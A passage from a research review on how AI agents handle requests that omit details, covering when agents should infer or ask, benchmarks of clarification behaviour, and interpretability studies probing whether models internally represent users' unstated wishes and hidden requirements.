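On one benchmark, removing details from the questions lowered scores for answering the original question by 60% to 65%. Citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so nothing in a report would alert the reader to the problem. One question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Other omissions did no harm, such as when a question about treating eczema no longer specified moderate-to-severe cases and the agent covered them anyway.

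"Showed no awareness" is sometimes too harsh a description. The shortened question about bleeding makes sense as a question about bleeding in general, so an agent that answers it hasn't necessarily overlooked anything. A clarifying question from DR Tulu would also have been of little use, because the version the junior researchers used couldn't continue a conversation after its first answer.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more points than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the gaps that are hardest to fill, which would make this comparison unfair to stated assumptions. The scores also don't reflect that a reader who sees the assumption knows what to correct. This helps when the agent can rewrite a report, but much less when it has already deleted a branch.

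The junior researchers' questions also show a limit of Gricean reasoning, which assumes that speakers leave out only what the listener can supply. As Wen and colleagues point out, people often use a research agent without knowing exactly what they need, or without the technical terms to ask for it. An agent that treats their omissions as deliberate will misread them, much as builders misread Lisa.

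### Gaps that context can and cannot settle

A gap is recoverable if the agent can fill it from the conversation, general knowledge or the environment, and unrecoverable if only the user can fill it. The agent should infer what's missing when a gap is recoverable, because asking would make the user supply information that the agent already has or can look up. Even perfect reasoning can't resolve an unrecoverable gap, because the evidence available to the agent fits more than one reading.

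Many requests leave out both information the agent can look up and information only the user has. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, give the example of a traveller who wants a later flight. One agent asks for a ticket number that it could have looked up. Another looks up the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong one. In 19,022 steps from a customer-service benchmark, Li and colleagues found that 89.1% of the gaps could be filled from the system or its rules, and 10.9% only by the user.

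Their method for telling the two apart has the agent propose several interpretations of the user's goal and estimate its next action under each. It then splits the total uncertainty about the action into two parts:

H(action) = I(action; goal) + H(action | goal)

H measures uncertainty. I(action; goal) is the part that comes from disagreement between interpretations, and H(action | goal) is the part that remains once the goal is fixed. Suppose "later" could equally well mean later that day or the next day, and each reading points to a different flight. All the uncertainty is then in I(action; goal), and the agent should ask the user. If both readings lead to the same two flights and the agent doesn't know which has seats, all the uncertainty is in H(action | goal), and the agent should check the booking system.

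With a small model, Qwen3-8B, this method raised average success from 17.4% to 28.2%. A version that could only ask the user reached 25.2%, and one that could only check the system reached 22.9%.

Agents often fail to fill gaps even when they could find the missing information. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist when the shopping cart already contains three other items. The instruction doesn't mention those items, but an agent that looks in the cart will see that it has to leave them out of the order. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failures in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. In 11, the agent never looked up the information it needed, and in another 10, it saw the information but then acted against it.

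ACCORD adds a second agent that reviews any action that would change something before it runs. This agent searches the record of what the first agent has seen, looks up missing facts without altering anything, and then approves or blocks the action. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. When GPT-5-mini critiqued its own proposed actions instead, its success rate fell slightly, to 40.1%.

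With a short prompt telling it to inspect things rather than assume them, GPT-5-mini achieved more than half of the gain, reaching 54.2%. Much of the original problem was therefore that the model didn't inspect things, and it could interpret what it found reasonably well once it did. But because ACCORD never asks the user, it can help only with recoverable gaps. In the branch example, it might find the colleague's unfinished work, but it couldn't choose between two branches that fit equally well.

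### Do the benchmarks separate the two kinds of gap?

The benchmarks mostly don't distinguish between gaps that an agent could fill using its environment and gaps that it couldn't. UnderSpecBench varies how well the instruction identifies the target, but it doesn't score cases where the environment would reveal the target separately from cases where it wouldn't. AM-Bench's categories don't follow the distinction either. An agent can't recover the missing instruction to count lines, but when a sales task no longer specifies which data to trust, a tool named "read primary data" still points to the right source. Wen and colleagues say agents should learn to tell the two kinds of gap apart, but their scores combine them.

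In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long office, coding and tool-use tasks, then sorted the resulting 285 versions by how agents performed on them. Agents reliably filled the gap in 70 versions, always failed in 121, where the gap was classed as critical, and had mixed results in the other 94. This shows which gaps agents did fill, but they may have been able to fill more. If an agent fails because it never opens the right file, the gap still counts as critical even though the answer was available.

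Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than deleting it, because agents then often make confident wrong assumptions. The wording may be partly responsible, since "the file" implies that there is one obvious file. An agent that follows normal conventions will therefore look for a likely candidate instead of noticing that something is missing.

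A cleaner test would keep the request the same and change only the environment. If the request were "Delete the old branch", the repository could contain one plausible branch or two, and the deletion could be easy or impossible to undo. A competent agent would act when there was one candidate, ask when there were two, and need stronger evidence before a deletion it couldn't reverse. An agent with a fixed habit of guessing or asking would behave much the same in all four cases.

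### How often should an agent ask?

If an agent asks about everything to avoid harmful guesses, its questions can become less effective as a safeguard. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, and people who nearly always approve may stop reading them closely.

When one person oversees several agents, the agents' questions also compete for that person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study this problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. One agent needs to know which time zone a sales report should use, and another whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While the person answers the first, the second has to wait. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent can search existing records, ask, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Choosing among these options with all the agents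 in mind reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules. Asking early can also help when an agent has other work to do, because the answer may arrive while it works.

Many questions are not useful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a separate small model to ask questions for it. Without training, this model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent's success rate was 14.9%, compared with 15.4% without questions. They then trained the model by rewarding it according to how much each answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%.

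When an agent guesses silently, the user doesn't know it has guessed. A question takes a little of the user's time, but an unnoticed mistake can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Asking less often is therefore an improvement only if the agent still asks the questions that matter. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the HiL-Bench benchmark penalises both unnecessary questions and failures to ask for help. *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods that ask about vague requests equally often can differ considerably in how well they judge whether a request needs clarification.

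Agents are better at judging when to ask for clarification if they separate two kinds of uncertainty. An agent shopping for a user may be unsure because many products look alike, or because "find me a shirt" leaves out the size and colour, and only the second is a reason to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had five models rate the two kinds separately on a set of tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. On household tasks, the models' average F1 score for asking at the right times was 73% higher than when they gave a single confidence rating.

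Even a well-timed question may not get the information the agent needs. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested agents on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and included both facts that would change the best plan and similar facts that wouldn't. Agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, people failed to mention the correcting fact in their replies 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a simulated user. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how much asking helps, and an agent that asks still has to interpret an incomplete answer.

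## Do models' internal states hold the intended meaning?

A coding agent that deletes the wrong branch may have failed to work out which one the developer meant. Or it may have identified the right branch but then followed a habit, such as picking the first plausible match. Both failures produce the same behaviour but need different fixes, and researchers can sometimes tell them apart by examining the model's internal activity.

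The internal states of small open models carry information about what a person wants from a reply, even when the person only hints at it. Some of these models still fail to act on that information. There is weaker evidence that models interpret remarks partly with the same internal units they use to reason about other people's beliefs. No published study appears to have tested whether a model's internal states represent an omitted colour or number.

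### Reading and changing internal states

A language model processes text in layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, and the next layer revises those lists. The list for the last token of a prompt matters most here, because the model uses its final version to predict the first word of the answer.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from these numbers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model in the block game has settled on blue or red. They run the model on a few hundred instructions, save the list of numbers h at one layer just before the model answers, and label each list with the colour the speaker meant. They then fit a weight for each number so that

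probability of blue = σ(w · h + b)

comes out high for the blue cases and low for the red ones. Here w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Finally, they test the probe on instructions that they left out of the fitting.

If the probe succeeds, the model's state contains information that separates blue from red. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have found something that merely accompanies the label, such as a word that is more common in one group. Researchers can check how well a classifier does by counting words, and how well the probe does by luck when it is fitted to shuffled labels.

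Steering tests whether a change to the internal state changes the output. The researcher chooses a direction v, often the probe's own weights, and adds a multiple of it while the model writes its answer:

h′ = h + αv

If the direction v stands for "blue" and the model switches from red blocks to blue ones, the researcher can control the choice through v, but the model may not normally make the choice that way.

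Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, study a feature of the small model Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question names something the model has little information about. Raising the feature well beyond any value it takes on ordinary text increased the share of such questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When Che and Li set the feature at a single token to a value near the top of its normal range, the share rose by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. An extreme value at the same token added 12 points. Extreme values may therefore affect parts of the network that ordinary variation does not.

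Ablation means disabling part of the network, usually by setting its output to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. If performance drops, the model may have needed that part for the task, or disabling it may have disrupted another part the model needed. If performance doesn't drop, another part may hold the same information.

A less destructive method is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one prompt into another, so that the model receives values it produces naturally. Che and Li used a version of it on a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Copying the value for an unfamiliar name into a question about a familiar one reproduced 89% of the usual difference in how often the model declined to answer. The reverse copy eliminated only 7% of that difference. For a similar direction in Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. A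 researcher who ran only one of these tests could have badly misjudged the direction's effect in either model.

### Praise or criticism for a birdhouse

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used probes on messages in which someone shares something they made and wants either recognition or criticism. One sender says they don't usually share their work but are proud of this piece. Another asks the reader to be blunt and would rather hear about the flaws before publishing. Both messages end with the same words, in which the sender presents a birdhouse and adds that it works now. Kwon combined 60 objects with eight phrasings of each wish to make 120 messages.

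The probe used the model's internal state just before it replied. Kwon fitted the probe to seven of the eight pairs of phrasings and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each pair in turn. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. Counting words gave 48%, about the same as guessing. The best probes also reached 100% in the other five models, which have up to 14 billion parameters and include members of the Llama, Mistral and Phi families.

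The identical ending is only a partial safeguard, because a model carries information forward from earlier words, and its state at the end of a message can still reflect the wording at the beginning. The held-out phrasings are the more important control, since the probe scored 100% even at layer 6 in an easier version without them.

Even so, a word counter is fairly easy to beat. A model can group "be blunt" with "don't hold back", which share no words, if it represents their similar meanings. These senders also state what they want, so the result shows that the models understood the literal content of the messages, but not yet that they inferred anything from context.

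Kwon also checked whether the probe was detecting only the presence of a request, since the senders who wanted criticism asked for it and the others asked for nothing. When the others also made an explicit request, such as asking the reader just to celebrate with them, probes in four models still scored at least 89%, and usually well over 90%, compared with 69% for a classifier based on word counts.

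In the more relevant experiment, the sender did not state their wish. They mentioned only that the object was a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or that it was going into their portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. Probes identified the likely wish 87% to 95% of the time across the six models, compared with 65% for word counts.

Birthdays are warmer subjects than portfolios, so the probe might have been detecting warmth. To test this, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each wish, fitted a probe to the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It scored 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. Warmth probably isn't the whole explanation, but Llama's representation of the wish seems to depend a good deal on the setting.

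A model could also have learned to associate birthdays with praise and portfolios with criticism, without considering the particular sender. Messages whose senders want the opposite of what the occasion suggests would test this. For example, someone making a birthday present for a mother who builds furniture for a living and notices every crooked joint may well want to hear about the flaws. Kwon's warm messages from people who want criticism partly test this.

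Probes could also distinguish people who wanted a difficulty heard from people who wanted it solved, even when they hadn't said which. Accuracy was lower, at 71% to 86%, but still above the 57% from word counts, so the models' internal states hold information about more than one kind of wish.

The base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B gave 99% on the senders' stated wishes. A model can therefore learn to represent what a writer wants from prediction alone, as Andreas conjectured, but the result doesn't show that base models infer unstated wishes.

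### Representing a wish without acting on it

Kwon next examined what the models wrote to people who had said they wanted recognition. A reply counted as honouring the wish if it didn't offer unrequested feedback. The table shows the share of 60 replies that honoured the wish, before and after steering towards recognition.

| Model | Honoured by default | Honoured after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
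| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models failed to follow the wish in at least a third of their replies, although a probe could decode it perfectly. Many of these lapses were mild, such as a compliment followed by an offer of feedback. A program identified the lapses by searching for typical phrases, and its labels matched the majority judgement of three human raters, one of them Kwon, on 88% of a sample.

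In Qwen2.5-3B, Kwon first pushed along the average difference between the two groups of messages at layer 24, where the probe did best, but this failed. Pushing along the probe's weights at layer 30 worked. A moderate push raised the share of replies honouring the wish from 65% to 82%, and a stronger one raised it to 98%. An even stronger push made the text incoherent.

Searching like this can produce a setting that works only on the test items, so for two models Kwon chose the layer and strength using some of the objects and measured the effect on the rest. The share still rose from 70% to 100% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama-3.1-8B.

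Explicitly telling Qwen2.5-3B what the sender wanted also raised the share, to 93%, so the model could produce the right kind of reply without steering. But a vague reminder to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model took the reminder as permission to help. A summary of Grice's theory had improved GPT-4o's understanding of irony, so the effect of asking a model to think about the speaker evidently depends on the model, the task and the wording.

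The information was also available at earlier layers than those where steering worked. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at layer 24 left the share at 67%, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. This fits a model that first works out the wish and then fails to pass it on to the part that composes the reply. But Kwon points out that the same order might appear for features that a model acts on well.

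### What did the steering change?

The steering often suppressed criticism that people had asked for. When Kwon applied it to messages that asked for bluntness, the share of replies offering feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in another, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Kwon argues that the requested criticism was lost because the added wish for recognition overrode the request. A simpler explanation is that the direction just reduces feedback. Both explanations predict the loss, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Kwon's evidence against the simpler one is that the direction was nearly at right angles to a second direction, which separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But Kwon estimated the second direction from a small and unbalanced set of replies, and a noisy estimate can easily look unrelated to the first.

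Comparisons with random directions modestly support Kwon's reading, because the learned direction had a slightly larger effect than any random one in both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. On 24 messages, Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback in 17 replies when pushed along the learned direction towards criticism and in 3 when pushed towards recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference among 48 random directions of the same strength was 13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 16 with the learned direction and at most 15 with a random one.

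A probe could detect in all six models whether someone wanted a difficulty heard or solved, but there is no good evidence that the direction it found controls the models' replies. The learned direction changed 6 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 11 in Phi-3.5-mini, fewer than the best random directions, which changed 19 and 16.

Steering also wore off over longer replies in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. When steered towards recognition, it offered feedback in 3 of 24 cases with a limit of 45 tokens, and in 17 of 24 with a limit of 100. In the longer replies, it first acknowledged the work and then went back to giving advice.

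Kwon, an independent researcher, did the study alone, and nearly all the messages came from templates. The probe and the steering also worked on 23 messages that Kwon wrote without templates, but that sample is small and comes from the same person. The models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier.

The evidence that models represent what people want is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how the models use this information. The lapses probably come from a strong tendency to offer help. Post-training may cause this tendency, but Kwon didn't compare the replies of base and post-trained models.

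### A requirement that nobody mentions

A similar gap appears when a question leaves a practical requirement unstated. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) starts with the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommended walking because the car wash was close, even though the car has to be there too.

The researchers altered 100 such scenarios so that the hidden requirement no longer applied. In the car-wash case, the requirement would disappear if the person only wanted to ask about prices. A model that always gives the cautious answer does well on the originals and badly on the altered versions. Seven of the 14 models leaned toward the cautious answer. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got 89% of the originals right but only 60% of the altered versions. These models were partly relying on a default that suited the original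 questions.

Li and colleagues used a probe in two open models to tell whether the requirement applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. But the altered scenarios necessarily contain different words, so a word-count comparison like Kwon's would help show how much of this accuracy reflects inference.

They then patched in the internal state from a version that stated the requirement outright. In Qwen3-14B, the patch multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600. It had little effect on the altered scenarios, so it didn't simply make the model more cautious. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same patch had almost no effect.

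Li and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it when deciding. That is plausible for Qwen3-14B, although the patch replaced the model's whole state at the last token, which may have contained more than the requirement. GPT-OSS-20B answered 94% of the questions correctly when the requirement was explicit, so that information must be able to affect its answer. The patch covered only one layer and may have missed where this happens.

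Telling the models to think step by step or to list preconditions first raised accuracy on the originals by no more than about 4 points on average. It also widened the gap between the original and altered versions by more than 40 points, because the models began to mention the requirement whether or not it applied. A model therefore has to recognise when a consideration matters, as well as have access to it.

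### Do models reuse what they know about other minds?

Reasoning about speakers should draw on a more general ability to reason about what people believe and want. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between pragmatics and theory-of-mind scores across 48 models, and they also looked for this connection inside 20 of them.

The method comes from brain imaging. To find the regions that people use to think about other minds, neuroscientists compare brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories that also involve outdated information but don't require reasoning about anyone's beliefs. In a false-belief story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the question is where Tom will look first. In the matching story, a bus company changes a departure time after printing its schedule, and the question is what time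 the old schedule shows.

Tsvilodub and colleagues ran the models on hundreds of such stories and selected up to 1% of the units (single numbers in the layers' outputs), choosing those whose activity differed most between the two kinds. They used four sets of stories, covering false beliefs and desires, economic games, moral decisions, and deceptive or ironic remarks. They then set the chosen units to zero and retested the models on pragmatics, theory of mind and general language. For comparison, they also disabled the same number of units whose activity had differed little.

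The table gives the estimated loss of accuracy, averaged over all models and methods of selecting units. The estimates are on a statistical scale, so only their relative sizes are easy to interpret. A 95% interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind: loss against the intact model | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
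| Theory of mind: extra loss against the comparison units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics: loss against the intact model | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics: extra loss against the comparison units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language: loss against the intact model | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Pragmatics: extra loss against general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Disabling the units selected for reasoning about minds hurt performance on pragmatics, as expected if the two rely on a shared ability. But disabling the comparison units caused most of the same loss. On the log-odds scale usually used for this kind of analysis, a model that began at 70% on pragmatics would fall to about 63% without the selected units and about 65% without the comparison units, so only about two percentage points of the loss are specific to the selected units.

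The effect on pragmatics also wasn't credibly larger than the effect on general language. The estimates are in the expected direction, but the last interval in the table includes zero. General language performance may also have fallen about as much as pragmatic performance, since the interval for the general language loss runs up to 0.35. The selected units may therefore support language or reasoning more broadly.

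The units selected with deceptive and ironic remarks should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, but disabling them did no more damage than disabling the comparison units. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling, though the design of those stories may be partly responsible. The model had to label each remark as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, and the right label always differed between the two groups being compared, so the method could have picked out units that prepare the answer. The selected units were concentrated in the last layers, which fits this explanation. Only the units selected with stories about false beliefs or economic games mattered more to pragmatics and theory of mind than the comparison units did, and disabling the economic-games units also hurt general language performance.

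Disabling units also hurt entity tracking, or keeping track of which things are where, about as much as it hurt pragmatics and theory of mind. To predict where Tom will look, a model must remember both the bowl and the drawer. Many stories about misunderstandings require similar tracking. The tasks may share a reliance on tracking changing situations more than on understanding minds.

Post-trained models did somewhat better than base models across the tests of pragmatics and theory of mind, although the difference between medium-sized and large models was bigger. The researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, so the gain from post-training can't be explained by better writing, but it might be explained by greater familiarity with test questions. The estimate also combines both kinds of test, so it doesn't show how much post-training helps with pragmatics in particular.

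Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their evidence for a shared mechanism as suggestive, which seems right. Its main strength is that it includes an intervention on many models as well as correlated scores. However, setting units to zero is a crude intervention that can push a network into states that no ordinary text produces.

### Defaults or reasoning about speakers?

A learned default such as "repeat the last colour" needs no information about what the speaker wants, so Kwon's result on unstated wishes is some evidence against models having only such defaults. But it doesn't show whether a model reasons about the speaker or follows a distilled habit, because either could involve a compressed guess about the speaker's aim. The variation between warm and neutral messages in Llama looks more like a habit tied to particular settings than a general grasp of what people want.

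In the block game, Pia and Lisa both want the builder to match a structure, but they differ in how well they judge what the builder can work out. A model could represent a speaker's wish for praise perfectly and still not represent what a speaker expects the listener to know.

The entity-tracking result matters more here because carrying over a colour requires a record of what the last step added, whether the model reasons carefully or simply repeats the colour. If disabling some units erased the record of the blue tower, the model would stop choosing blue in either case. To distinguish the two, an ablation experiment on the block game would need to show that the model still had that record.

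These studies make it riskier to infer a lack of understanding from a bad response. GPT-5.1 gave lower certainty ratings with Lisa but never asked her a question, and Kwon's models offered advice even though a probe could detect in their internal states what people wanted. The cases aren't quite parallel, because a model's written certainty rating may not match its internal state. Outsiders can check this only in models with open weights.

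### The nearest work on missing information

Several studies use tasks similar to the block game but don't test whether models represent the missing detail itself. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, probed three models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions that lack a detail such as a time or place. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" is incomplete unless it specifies a country, such as Russia. The probes distinguished incomplete questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy, and most of the signal was in one to three units.

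Steering all the units also made the models ask for clarification or decline to answer in 54% to 93% of cases, on incomplete questions that they had always answered directly before. But the signal was already strong within the first five layers, which suggests that the probes may have relied on wording, such as whether a question names a country. The study also shows at most that a model detects missing information, not that it can infer what is missing, as Pia's listener has to.

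After steering, a model may report an ambiguity that isn't there. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for the birth year of the current Dalai Lama. The model treated the question as clear until the researchers added an "ambiguity" direction. It then described the question as slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title, although the word "current" specifies which one is meant.

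Models that control robots are closer to the block game because they turn instructions into actions. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found that robots succeeded more often on instructions for which a probe could better identify the target object, but it doesn't treat this as evidence of causation. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions to two robot models and patched internal states between the original and altered runs. Replacing a word with a vaguer one, such as "apple" with "fruit", had comparatively little effect, while swapping "left" and "right" had a large one. The robots may have used visual input to work out what the vaguer word meant, or they may have largely ignored it. The experiment measured whether language influenced the robots' movements, not whether they interpreted it correctly.

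### How to test for a missing colour

A good experiment would keep the wording and the recently mentioned colours the same and change only what the speaker knows. Suppose a tray holds red and blue blocks, and the builder also has a spare box of blue blocks that the speaker doesn't know about. The speaker asks for a tower of three blue blocks, which uses up the blue ones in the tray, and then writes, "Then stack two blocks in the front left corner." The builder could use either colour for this stack.

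In one version, the speaker can see that only red is left in the tray, so they must mean red. In the other, a screen hides the tray, so the speaker has no reason to think the blue has run out and probably means blue.

| Builder's method | Speaker can see the tray | Screen hides the tray |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last colour | Blue | Blue |
| Use what is left in the tray | Red | Red |
| Consider what the speaker knows | Red | Blue |

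People would need to play this version first, to confirm that they interpret the instruction as expected. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Bila and colleagues left out of their main experiment, would be a reasonable first model to test because it can build accurately and its weights are open. A probe could show whether its internal states encode that information is missing, even though its certainty ratings are uniformly high. Also testing the base version would show whether any such representation predates post-training.

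The researchers would fit a probe to complete instructions, where the speaker names the colour, and test it on the incomplete ones. If the probe's output was red when the speaker could see the tray and blue when they couldn't, the model would be representing the inferred colour in much the same form as a stated one. Swapping the roles of the colours across items would prevent the probe from succeeding by favouring one colour. A similar design could use stack heights to test instructions that leave out the number.

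Researchers could next swap internal states between the two versions. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) did this with pairs of sentences in which a small change of context alters what a pronoun refers to. Swapping the early-layer states at the changed word switched the model's prediction, and the effect began to fade around layer 9. In the block game, the researchers would swap the states at the clause about the screen. A swap in the earliest layers is almost the same as editing the prompt, so they would need to follow the information into later layers, where the model has connected it to the speaker.

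With two speakers in one session, the model also has to keep track of which one can see the tray. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests whether models link pairs of items by giving both members the same internal tag. It replaces one pair's tag with the other's and checks whether the model then gives the other pair's answer. If a model links Pia to the open tray and Lisa to the screen in this way, switching the tags should change how it interprets the same instruction.

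If either intervention changed the model's choice from red to blue, and the model still placed two blocks in the right corner, that would be good evidence that the speaker's knowledge drives the inference. The swap copies natural values, which avoids the main problem with strong steering. Researchers should run it in both directions. If nothing changed, the model might be using a default, or the swap might have missed another copy of the information. The model's original answers would help to decide between these explanations, because choosing blue in both versions would give no evidence that it used information about what the speaker could see.

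The same probe could track the model's state through a session with Lisa. After several misleading omissions, the inferred colour should become harder to read from that state, or other colours should become nearly as prominent, while colours that Lisa names remain as clear as before. Such a change would show that the model keeps what a speaker said separate from what it has inferred, even if it keeps building with the last colour and never asks a question.
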